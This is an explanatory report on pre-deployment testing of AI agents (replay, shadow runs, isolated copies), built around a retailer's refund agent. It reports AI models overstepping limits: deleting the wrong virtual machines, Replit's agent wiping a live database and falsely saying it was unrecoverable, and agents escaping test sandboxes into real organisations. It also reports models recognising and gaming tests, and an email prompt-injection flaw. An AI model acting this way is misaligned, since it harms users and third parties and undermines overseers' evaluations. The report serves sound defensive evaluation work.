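The original run lets the second model return the same result for an identical call and a plausible one for a similar call. It also preserves failures such as a dropped connection, which are worth keeping because unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave.

Williams and colleagues tested the arrangement on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge built on GPT-5.4 received the start of each task and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from chance. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits appeared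 to add up.

That result shows that one judge could not tell the runs apart. OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.6 Sol with that model as the judge, and the model picked the simulated run 42% of the time. The agent and the tasks had also changed, so the drop does not prove that newer models recognize the simulation more easily. The 2026 test used only tasks for which OpenAI had saved the complete state of the code. A retailer that never kept snapshots of its order records would probably get a less convincing simulation.

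Checking whether the simulation produces the right rates of misbehavior is more useful than checking whether it looks real, because a realistic run can still mislead. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates were close to those in real use.

The further the new agent departs from the original run, the less that run helps and the more the second model has to invent. Read-only access can also bring back the hindsight problem, since the courier's page shows where the parcel is today. A simulated payment tool, like a preview, cannot rule out double payments.

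### What the replays of coding agents found

OpenAI's replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. The company counts an action as seriously unwanted if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object, for example deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines, but the agent couldn't find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others instead.

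Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate in the replays as about 1 in 400 tasks. Coding tasks differ too much from refund requests for that figure to apply to both, but at the retailer's volume the same rate would mean five such actions a day, compared with a break-even point of three severe errors.

According to the same system card, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not fairly test them because it had since changed its replay software too much. A team that improves its replay software should keep the old version running until it has checked the forecasts made with it.

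In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest. But the graders could also be missing more, because they rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's system card reports that this reasoning reveals substantially less about misbehavior than that of earlier models. Astra may also have recognised the replay as a test more often.

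### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. Replaying past cases should reduce the problem because the requests come from real people.

Replays of ordinary conversations can pass for real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify a mixture of material as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests. The conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help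 with schoolwork.

They also searched the model's reasoning for metagaming, their term for thinking about how someone will grade or monitor its work. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of runs in the conventional tests.

These figures come from GPT-5.2 replayed on its own ChatGPT conversations. In a long agent task, a simulated tool has many more chances to return something odd. OpenAI still found very little metagaming when it replayed coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for Astra give more reason for doubt. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra cybersecurity tasks in which other language models simulated every tool. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behavior.

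In separate tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of runs at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not strong evidence either way. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

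OpenAI now accepts that agents may be able to detect replays too. Its *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistent answers from simulated tools can reveal that the environment is artificial, even when the task came from a real user.

In one OpenAI study, models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Other models may behave better when they suspect a test, so replay can overstate or understate the live rate of misbehavior, and adding a fixed safety margin does not correct for this. Models that did better in the study's tests still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that replay remains useful for choosing between two agents even when its absolute rates are inaccurate.

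### One turn, and simulated customers

Deployment Simulation regenerates only one turn, meaning everything the model does between one user message and the next. After that, the recorded conversation no longer matches what the new agent did. For example, if staff paid a refund in the original case, the customer's next message might be "thank you", which makes no sense as a reply to an agent that has just refused the refund.

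Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That may not hold for a refund dispute, where the agent might refuse a doubtful claim twice and give in when the customer insists a third time. In an account of its long-running agents, OpenAI says a test is most useful when its tasks are as long as those in real use.

Testing longer exchanges requires a simulated customer. In OpenAI's mental-health tests for GPT-5.6, simulated users hold extended conversations that change with the model's replies. Such tests can reveal faults that appear only after many messages. OpenAI made these users adversarial and built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so it cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. A team therefore can't use tests like these to estimate how often customers will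 encounter a fault.

The simulation can forecast rates only if the simulated customers behave like real ones. The retailer could check this by adapting the judge test. It would cut off finished conversations before the customer's second message, have the simulator write that message, and ask reviewers to pick out the real one. It should also compare how simulated and real customers act, such as how many accept a refusal and how many send new evidence. If the simulated customers accepted every refusal, the replay would miss errors that the agent makes under pressure, even if each message read convincingly.

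### What old records leave out

Rare faults are likely to be missing from any sample. For example, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and the retailer would need 100 days to receive that many requests.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the cases where severe errors are most likely, then correcting for the oversampling. The retailer might replay every past request above $200 and one in ten of the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each error among the smaller requests ten times and each error among the larger ones once. The retailer would learn more about expensive mistakes for the same amount of grading, but only if it has guessed correctly where they occur.

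Old records also cannot show how an agent will use powers that nobody had when the cases arose. If the retailer lets its agent offer store credit for the first time, the records will have no examples of customers asking for it, arguing over its value or trying to claim it twice. Customers may also change their behavior. Once word spreads that the agent pays small claims within seconds, the retailer may receive more false claims, which last month's requests will not include.

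## Running the agent on live inputs while withholding its actions

Shadow mode removes two weaknesses of replay. The refund agent receives today's requests instead of last month's, and its lookups return current results, so the retailer doesn't have to reconstruct old records. Staff still handle every request, and none of the agent's own actions take effect. (Hospitals test diagnostic software in much the same way and call it a silent trial.)

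Staff decide what happens to every customer, so the retailer learns what the agent would have done but rarely what the result would have been.

### Building the shadow run

The retailer can build the run in seven steps:

1. Copy each request. When a request reaches the staff's queue, the software sends a copy to the agent. The original must not wait for the copy, so that a crash on the agent's side leaves staff unaffected.
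2. Freeze the context. The software saves everything the agent starts with: the message, the order record, the refund policy in force, and the versions of the model and its instructions.
3. Let reads through. The agent looks up orders and deliveries in the real systems.
4. Intercept writes. The software catches every call that would pay, edit or send something.
5. Return a stand-in result. The software replies as if the action had worked, so that the agent continues with the task.
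6. Record the proposal. The software saves the proposed action, with the time, at the moment the agent makes it.
7. Compare. Once staff have closed the case, the software sets their decision beside the agent's.

Live lookups can bring back the hindsight problem within minutes. Suppose a clerk pays a refund at 10:04 and the agent opens the order record at 10:05. The record now shows the refund, so the agent may copy the clerk's decision or conclude that it has nothing left to do. The retailer should start the agent as soon as a request arrives, log the time of every lookup, and exclude cases in which a clerk changed the record before the agent read it. It should also count these exclusions, because a slow agent will have more cases excluded, probably the long and difficult ones.

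The software that carries out tool calls has to intercept the agent's actions, since a model can ignore an instruction to send nothing. That software should let through only the reads that someone has tested and block everything else, including any tool added later. As a second barrier, the agent's login should have no write permission.

The stand-in results affect what the agent does next. If the payment tool returns an error, the agent may stop there, and the retailer won't see the email the agent would have written. If the tool reports success, the agent may check the order again, find no refund in the live record and try to pay a second time. The log would then contain a double payment caused by the test itself. To avoid this, the software can keep a list of withheld writes and add them to whatever the agent reads later in the same case. If the stand-in always reports success, the test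 also won't show how the agent would handle a declined payment or a timeout.

### What to record

The retailer saves each proposal at once, as GitHub advises. For corrections that people or programs make afterwards, GitHub lists four things to record. Applied to the refund agent, they might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Type of actor | A clerk, a supervisor or a program | A program may have changed the record without judging the decision |
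| Manual or automated source | A supervisor reversed the refund by hand | A deliberate reversal is stronger evidence of a mistake |
| Trust status | A trained fraud reviewer, or an employee in their first week | The retailer may count only the first as a correct answer |
| Where the correction came from | The live order system, or the test area | A correction in the test area may concern an invented case |

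GitHub also recommends keeping the live system as the only authoritative record of what happened. Its example layout stores predictions, corrections and reports separately from live events. The retailer would likewise store the agent's proposals outside the order database, so that a clerk doesn't mistake a proposed refund for a real one.

Staff should not see the agent's proposal before they decide. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) suggest introducing agents to smaller companies in a "read-first" form that can search, compare and draft but cannot write to any system. They present no field data. Their idea is a sensible way to begin using an agent, but it is flawed as a test because a clerk who reads the agent's draft first may simply accept it, which would raise agreement between the two even if the drafts were poor.

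### Consequences that remain

A shadow run still handles real people's data. The log of one refund case can contain a name, an address, a list of purchases and a complaint, and the retailer would accumulate 60,000 such logs in a month. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends minimizing the personal data in agents' logs and redacting them where necessary. The retailer could replace each account number with a code that still shows whether the money would have gone to the right account, and delete the rest after review. If another company runs the model, each request also leaves the retailer's systems, even though no email goes out.

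The agent also adds load and cost. If it makes six lookups per request, the order system has to answer 12,000 more queries a day, and staff will notice if that system slows down. If the model costs $0.30 per request, the run costs $600 a day and saves nothing, because staff still do all the work. The retailer can cap the agent's query rate or give it a random half of the requests, which still yields 1,000 cases a day.

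Some read operations have side effects. Opening a customer's message can mark it as read, so that a clerk overlooks it. Following a link can use up a one-time download or let a fraudster know that someone opened it. Fetching a web page can also leak data if the address contains it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a specially written email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. An agent in shadow mode that fetches any address it finds is open to the same kind of attack. The retailer should check each read tool for side effects beforehand and restrict web access to an approved list.

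### Reviewing disagreements

The retailer has to define agreement before counting it. The agent's email will rarely match a clerk's word for word, so the definition might require the same decision, an amount within $1 and the same receiving account.

Suppose the agent and the staff agree in 92% of cases. The other 8% come to 160 cases a day, and a reviewer has to judge each one. At 5 minutes per case, that takes 800 minutes, or about 13 hours, and costs $480 a day. Over two weeks, the retailer would pay $6,720 to review 2,240 disagreements.

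Whether 92% agreement is good depends on how often staff approve requests in full and how often they agree with each other. If staff approve 90% of all requests in full, a program that approved everything would reach 90% agreement, so the retailer should report agreement separately for the requests that staff refused. If two clerks who decide the same request independently agree 93% of the time, an agent at 92% is about as consistent with the staff as they are with each other.

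Agreement also doesn't prove that both decisions were right. The same forged receipt can fool both the clerk and the agent, and both can misread the same unclear policy. If they make the same mistake in 1% of all requests, then 20 of the 1,840 decisions they agree on each day are wrong, and reviewing only the disagreements would find none of them. If the retailer also spent a little over three hours a day checking 40 agreed cases, it would expect to find about six shared mistakes in two weeks.

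Reviewers can sort the disagreements into four groups: the agent was wrong, the clerk was wrong, both decisions were acceptable, or either the agent or the clerk lacked information. *RecSys Factory* (2026), a report on agents that help run recommendation systems, gives examples of missing information. The software it describes records the agent's diagnosis and proposed change before a person judges them. Some diagnoses were coherent but broke business rules that the agent had no access to. In other cases, the operator knew about an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that nobody had written down for the agent. The pilot was small, with 16 runs by test users over 8 days, but the same problem could easily arise with refunds. If a clerk refuses a claim because a colleague mentioned a fraud ring that morning, the retailer should give the agent better information before blaming its judgement.

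A reviewer can say which decision looks better, but the retailer observes only the consequences of the staff's decision:

| Staff's decision | Agent's proposal | What the retailer may learn later | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | Whether the claim was fraudulent | Little, since the decisions match |
| Pay | Refuse | Whether the claim was fraudulent | How an honest customer would have reacted to a refusal |
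| Refuse | Pay | Whether the customer complained | Whether the payment would have led to further fraud |
| Refuse | Refuse | Whether the customer complained | Whether the claim was honest, if the customer gave up |

The third row is the most worrying for this retailer because paying a fraudster is its most expensive error. Staff prevented the payment, so the accounts show no loss, and a reviewer has to estimate what it would have been.

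### How mistakes can compound

Shadow mode has a larger blind spot in cases that take many steps. Suppose the agent proposes telling a customer with a damaged lamp to contact the manufacturer. The clerk asks for a photo instead, the customer sends one, and the agent, which sees the real conversation, then proposes a sensible refund. In live use, there would have been no photo, and the customer might have been writing to the manufacturer. Because the clerk's actions keep putting the case back on course, the agent never has to deal with a situation that its own mistake created.

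Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter for software that learns to copy an expert. Let *T* be the number of steps in a task. Let *ε* be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice at a given step, measured in the situations that the expert's own actions lead to. A shadow run measures the same kind of error, with staff as the expert. If a bad step costs at most 1, then the learner acting alone can cost more than the expert by up to

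*T*²*ε*.

If every mistake affected only its own step, the extra loss would be at most *Tε*. For a task of 20 steps (*T*) with an error rate of 1% per step (*ε*), *T*²*ε* is 4 and *Tε* is 0.2, so compounding can make the extra loss up to twenty times as large.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple argument for the square. The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1). If the learner gets every step wrong from then on, it makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, about 18% of tasks contain a mistake, and those tasks have almost 11 bad steps on average. The average over all tasks is about 2 bad steps, ten times as many as without compounding.

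The formula gives a worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems show growth with the square of *T*, but also proves a milder bound, *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a refund task, *u* is small if the agent opens the wrong order, because a clerk can open the right one, but large if the agent pays a fraudster, because no later step recovers the money.

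A shadow run cannot supply the *ε* in this second bound, because Ross and colleagues measure it in situations that the learner's own actions lead to. Their training method, DAgger, collects such situations by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. The retailer could do something similar by letting the agent act in an isolated copy of its systems and having clerks judge the cases where it has already gone wrong.

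### What driving studies found

Researchers on self-driving cars have measured this gap directly by testing planners, the programs that decide where a car should go, in two ways. In an open-loop test, as *DriveE2E* (2025) explains, both the other vehicles and what the planner sees come from a recording, so the planner's decisions affect neither. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a simulated car, and its decisions affect what happens next. A shadow run of an agent is close to an open-loop test on live data.

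Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction errors on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, then found that the two kinds of score could even run in opposite directions. They used 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each, based on real traffic. All scores run from 0 to 100:

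| Planner | Match with the recorded human driver | Driving score, other cars replay their recorded paths | Driving score, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned from human driving) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (simple rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules plus short simulations) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's own recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open matched the human drivers best of the three planners, although it received only the line of the planned route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other vehicles. Those inputs are usually enough to guess what a person did next. Once PDM-Open was in control, its small errors accumulated, and in one example it drove off the road. IDM sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its match score but caused no harm. The human path scored only 80 when the other cars reacted,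 presumably because it suited the original traffic and could not adapt.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) cautions that the reacting cars in this simulator follow rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. This advantage can explain only a small part of IDM's lead over PDM-Open, since IDM did about as well when the other cars repeated their recorded paths.

Checking planned actions for specific failures can predict performance better than comparing them with what a human did. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for newer driving planners. Distance from the human driver's path had no significant relationship with closed-loop performance. A score that checked the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score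 across eight planners, where 1 would mean that both scores put the planners in the same order. Eight planners is a small sample, but the retailer can apply the idea by checking each proposed refund against its definition of an unauthorised payment, as well as against what the clerk did.

One of the eight, SafeDrive, had the best collision score on recorded data but fell from third place overall to fifth in closed-loop driving, where the test penalised it for going too slowly. *WorkIng* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, explains that recorded data hide this problem because the recording moves the car at the human driver's pace, however cautious the planner is. Shadow mode would hide the same problem in an overcautious refund agent that asked every customer for another photo. The agent would look careful because staff would still close each case, but in live use unfinished cases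 would pile up.

The closed-loop results come from simulators. A car also makes far more decisions per minute than a refund agent, so its errors have more chances to build up. A five-step refund should show a smaller gap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, treats scores on recorded data as indirect evidence and recommends pairing them with at least one test in which the surroundings react.

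### Agents that operate computers

Evidence from agents that use phones and websites is closer to the refund case. Developers often give such an agent the recorded screen at each step and check whether it chooses the same action as a person did. *GUI-Libra* (2026) points out that a match is good evidence and a mismatch is ambiguous, because several actions may be correct. (With refunds, even a match is weaker evidence, since clerks make mistakes.) The paper also proves a lower limit on the agent's success rate when it acts alone:

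success rate ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*)

*H* is the number of steps, *M* the share of steps at which the agent matches the recorded action, and *η* the share at which it chooses a different but valid one. *C* measures how far the agent's own actions take it into situations that are rarer in the records. It equals 1 if the agent meets every situation as often as it appears in the records.

In a five-step refund, the agent might match the clerk 96% of the time, and reviewers might accept another 2% of its choices. The agent would then succeed in at least 90% of cases if *C* is 1, but the guarantee falls to 70% if *C* is 3. The retailer can estimate *M* and *η* in shadow mode, but it can learn *C* only by letting the agent act. The formula also assumes that the agent never reaches a kind of situation that is missing from the records, which is doubtful for a new agent.

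A change in scoring can make recorded data more informative. An ordinary test gives the agent the person's earlier actions as its history, even where the agent would have acted differently. The test in *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the agent's own earlier actions and reasoning, and stops when the agent first departs from the recorded path. Across several agents, scores on this test accounted for 93% of the variation in success in AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in working phone apps, compared with 47% and 40% for two ordinary tests. Lu and colleagues devised the score themselves, so an independent check would be useful.

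Stopping at the first mismatch leaves the rest of the case untested. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) instead returns to the recorded action at that step and continues. The retailer could combine both methods by letting the agent keep its own notes until it first differs from the clerk, recording how far it got, and then continuing from the clerk's version.

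Shadow results can also understate an agent's ability. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same agent consistently did better in working Chinese phone apps than on recorded tasks from such apps. In the working apps, it could recover from a wrong tap or reach the goal by another route, while on a recorded task a single wrong step counted as failure. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, notices the mistake and opens the right one, the retailer shouldn't score the case as a failure.

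### Customers who never answer

In shadow mode, customers respond only to staff. If the agent drafts a request for a receipt, the software withholds it, so nobody answers. Likewise, no customer gets angry if the agent refuses a claim coldly or writes back if its explanation is confusing.

A simulated customer could supply the missing answer, but it may not behave like a real one. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) studies agents that need information from a human operator to make a good plan. In its experiments, a language model given a simple prompt to play the operator answered differently from people in that role. One difference mattered for the test results. If an operator mentions the missing fact when rejecting a plan, the agent can repair the plan without having asked a good question. A customer may help a refund agent in the same way by replying, "No, I returned the blue one." A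 simulated customer that gives away too many of these facts will make the agent look better at asking questions than it is.

The simplest solution is to stop testing a case when the agent tries to write to the customer, unless the clerk asked essentially the same thing. If that stops 15% of cases early, the retailer has no evidence about how the agent would finish 300 requests a day. It should report these cases separately because they probably include most of the disputes.

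### A shadow run in which nothing happened

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports a shadow run of a program that checks a live agent system's output for internal errors that the agent has turned into believable text. In one earlier incident, the system had written an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on an error page. Five fixed rules flag suspicious text, and a language model reviews whatever they flag. During the shadow run, the findings went into a separate part of a daily report and could not change any quality score or alert anyone.

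Before reading the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for switching the checker on. Every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the checker had to have at least one confirmed catch or a clean period, and it had to cost almost nothing on clean days.

On the day Wu connected the checker, one rule wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten sources legitimately repeat, and it would have done so every day. Wu corrected the rule that day, before the registered period began, and the checker then raised no alarms for 26 days. It went live on July 25 and raised no alarms in the 12 days of live operation that Wu analysed.

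The shadow run was worthwhile because its first day exposed a fault that would otherwise have produced false alerts every day. The 26 clean days are some evidence that the repaired checker will not raise many false alarms, but they do not show whether it can catch a real failure, because a program that did nothing would have left the same record. Wu therefore calls the checker's live precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, undefined. In separate tests on stored examples, the checker caught all six failures of known kinds but none of the four of new kinds.

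The silence could also have come from a fault in the test setup. Before the switch, Wu discovered that the setting for turning on the checker never reached the program, so the checker would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. Wu also found that the checker's automated tests had been adding invented failures to the live score history for about two months. On the first live day, an audit showed that the checker's findings arrived too late to affect the scores, contrary to the report.

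Wu's willingness to promote the checker after a clean period was reasonable, because a false alarm does little harm and one setting returns the checker to shadow mode. The retailer has less reason to rely on a clean period, because returning the refund agent to shadow mode would not recover money already paid out.

The retailer can plant known errors here too by adding a few fraudulent claims each day to the agent's copy of the queue. If the agent proposes to pay one and the reviewers don't notice, a lack of reported errors means little. The retailer should also compare the number of saved proposals with the number of requests. If 2,000 requests arrive and the log contains 1,400 proposals, the other 600 are missing data, and the retailer must not count them as cases without errors.

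## Letting the agent act in an isolated copy of the real system

In an isolated copy of the retailer's systems, the refund agent's payments go through instead of only being logged, as they are in shadow mode. Each payment changes the copied order record, and the agent's next step depends on the changed record. No clerk corrects the case after a mistake, so the retailer can see how the agent handles situations created by its own errors.

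The retailer can also check the combined result of many cases. GitHub recommends a non-production target when people need to inspect the state a workflow produces rather than its intended changes. Suppose the agent works through 500 requests in the copy and approves 400 refunds, but the payment ledger then shows 403 payments and only 398 order records mention a refund. A reviewer reading 400 sensible proposals would miss these errors.

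Wrong permissions can cause such a mismatch. The agent's login might let it pay any refund but not edit orders older than 90 days. The agent then refunds an old order but fails to update the record, and the next clerk who opens it sees no refund and may pay again. The team can catch this in the copy only if the agent's login has the same permissions there as in live use. If the team gives it an administrator's login for convenience, every write will succeed.

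Concurrency, meaning several processes working at once, causes other faults. If the agent and a clerk open the same order at 10:04, both see no refund on it, and each may pay one. Testing one request at a time never produces this situation, so the retailer should start two runs on the same order in the same second and have a script edit other records while the agent is using them.

### A refund paid twice after a timeout

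In the copy, the retailer can find out whether its agent pays twice when a confirmation gets lost. When the agent refunds $80 for a lamp, a stand-in payment service records the payment but sends no reply, so the agent's payment tool reports a timeout. The retailer should also test a request that gets lost before any payment is made, when the agent should try again, and a pending payment that doesn't show up in status checks for several minutes. An agent that checks the payment status before trying again passes the first two tests but can fail the third, because the check finds no payment and the agent sends the refund again.

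The usual protection against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a label attached to each payment request. A service that receives the same label twice pays only once. This fails if the agent's tool creates a new label for every call, because the service then treats a retry as a separate payment.

The retailer's own software should therefore create the label from both the order number and the item. A customer who writes twice about the same lamp has two case numbers, so a label based on the case number would allow two refunds. A label based on the order number alone would block a legitimate refund for a second item. The combined label does block a second partial refund for the same lamp, but staff can handle that by hand.

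Suppose the retailer forces 300 timeouts in one afternoon and the agent issues the refund twice in 12 of them, or 4%. If the live payment service loses two confirmations a day, the retailer should expect a double refund about every 12 days. Its hard gate allows no unauthorised payments, including repeated refunds, so the retailer has to fix the payment software and run the 300 cases again.

### Building the copy

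The retailer can build the copy in six steps:

1. Copy the database. A branch is a quick way to do this for a large database, because it shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences. The database company Neon suggests that developers treat each saved state as an isolated test bed and roll back if something doesn't work. The retailer can run two versions of its agent from exactly the same starting state.
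2. Mask personal data. Before the agent gets access, software replaces names, addresses and account numbers with invented ones. Each customer needs the same invented name everywhere, or the agent cannot match a complaint to an order. If six accounts share a delivery address, their masked versions should share one too, because that pattern may indicate fraud. Customers' messages are the hardest part, since people put names and phone numbers anywhere in the text.
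3. Replace the payment and mail services. The stand-in payment service keeps a ledger and moves no money. The stand-in mail server accepts every message and delivers it to a single test mailbox. Both should sometimes refuse a request or reply late, as real services do.
4. Issue separate credentials. The agent's passwords and keys should work in the copy and fail everywhere else. The team should also search the copied settings for live keys and remove them.
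5. Close outside connections. The safest approach is to block all outgoing traffic and then permit named services one at a time. Copied records can contain live web addresses that the order software contacts automatically when a record changes. These can carry an agent's actions out of the copy, just as the Windows junctions led Claude Code from a copied folder to the live files.
6. Delete the copy. The team keeps the ledger and logs it needs, revokes the credentials and deletes the rest. GitHub advises keeping the test target thin and disposable so that it does not become a second system that people have to maintain.

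The team has to mask customers' details before it creates a branch for the agent. If it branches the live database directly, the branch will contain the real details.

### Real records or invented ones

A team can avoid masking altogether by generating records for a fictional business. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, used language models to generate the records of two fictional companies, one selling to businesses (29,101 records) and one to consumers (54,569). They loaded these into working Salesforce systems and had experienced professionals try sample tasks. About 67% of the professionals rated the business-to-business data realistic or highly realistic, and 62% said the same of the business-to-consumer data.

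The agents in these tests could search the records and write replies, but they had no tool for changing a record. An agent only had to name the right queue to pass a case to it. The tests can show whether an agent finds the right answer in a large set of customer records, but they can't reveal a double payment or a missing permission.

TechRadar's *Salesforce reveals digital twin for business ops* describes CRMArena-Pro as a service that lets a company build a "digital twin" of its operations and test agents there. The research paper covers only the two fictional companies, so it provides no evidence that results in a twin predict results in the real business. A retailer considering such a service should ask whether the agent can write to the twin and compare the twin's records with the retailer's real ones.

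The agents' scores come from early 2025 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but the change in scores between two versions of the test is still useful for designing a copy. On the consumer tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 58% of the time when the request contained everything it needed, and 30% of the time when a simulated customer gave out the details a few at a time. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of its failures and found that the agent had not obtained all the necessary information in 9, while the simulated customer had made a mistake in only 1. If the retailer's test requests are all complete, its copy will probably make the agent look better than it is.

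Invented records expose no real customer's data, and a team can include as many fraud attempts as it wants. But they contain only the irregularities someone thought of. A masked copy of real records also contains ones nobody may have anticipated, such as an order that a clerk entered twice or an address typed into the wrong field. The retailer could use invented records while still changing the agent every day, then use a masked copy, with some invented fraud cases added, to decide whether the agent passes the gate.

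### Realism against isolation

Each live service the retailer connects to the copy makes it more realistic, but also gives the agent a way to affect someone outside it.

| Live connection | What it adds to the test | What could go wrong | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order database, read-only | Today's orders | The agent puts real customers' details in its logs | A masked copy, refreshed every night |
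| Courier's tracking page | Real delays and outages | The agent includes private data in the address it requests | Saved tracking results |
| Mail server | Real formatting and delivery failures | A customer receives a test email | A server that delivers only to a test mailbox |
| Payment service | Real refusals and waiting times | The agent pays real money | The provider's test mode, or a stand-in |
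| Software downloads | Any program the agent needs | The download service gives the agent a route to the internet | A fixed set of programs, installed beforehand |

The retailer can decide whether to open each connection by checking which test results depend on it. A test of double payments does not need the courier's page. If a later test needs it, the team can open the connection for that test and close it afterwards.

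The substitutes also have a drawback, because they simulate only the failures their builders expected. The payment provider's real service may return an error that nobody at the retailer has seen. The retailer will discover some of these errors only when the agent makes real payments, so those payments should start small.

### Replit's shared database

Replit's coding agent builds apps from users' descriptions. In July 2025, it deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, which Jason Lemkin founded as a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr's published account, it had spent nine days building an app when the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent did this despite clear instructions to change nothing, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

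The agent could do this because development and live use shared one database, which SaaStr had not realised. The agent then claimed that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin restored it himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the records were real but the app was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to SaaStr, the announcement came within 72 hours.

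Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement, in which the agent can change the development database and read a regularly updated copy of the live data, but cannot write to the live database. Each environment has its own connection setting under the same name, so the app's code doesn't have to change when it moves between them.

Publishing an app is the one remaining way for changes made in development to reach the live database. Replit applies changes in the structure of the development database to the live one, so if the agent has deleted a column during development, publishing could delete real data. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of the live system for testing them, and waits for the user's approval. This is much safer than a shared database, but it still relies on the user noticing the warning.

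The separation also took time to reach every app. Some older apps shared a database with the apps users had copied them from, and Replit did not shut those databases down until June 8, 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion. Its documentation still explains how an owner can check whether an older app uses one database for both purposes.

People may also undo the separation because it slows them down. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called separate databases "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Another suggested connecting the live app to the development database. The retailer can reduce this temptation by refreshing the copy every night with masked data from the live system, and never moving data the other way. It should also require a second person to approve any change to the connection settings.

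### The containment failures of 2026

Separate environments can also fail to contain an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had reached real organizations from test environments that were meant to be isolated. Both companies had been running cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a simulated target.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in its service for installing software.

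According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment left the test machines connected to the internet, so Anthropic's agents could reach real systems without breaking out. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organizations. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

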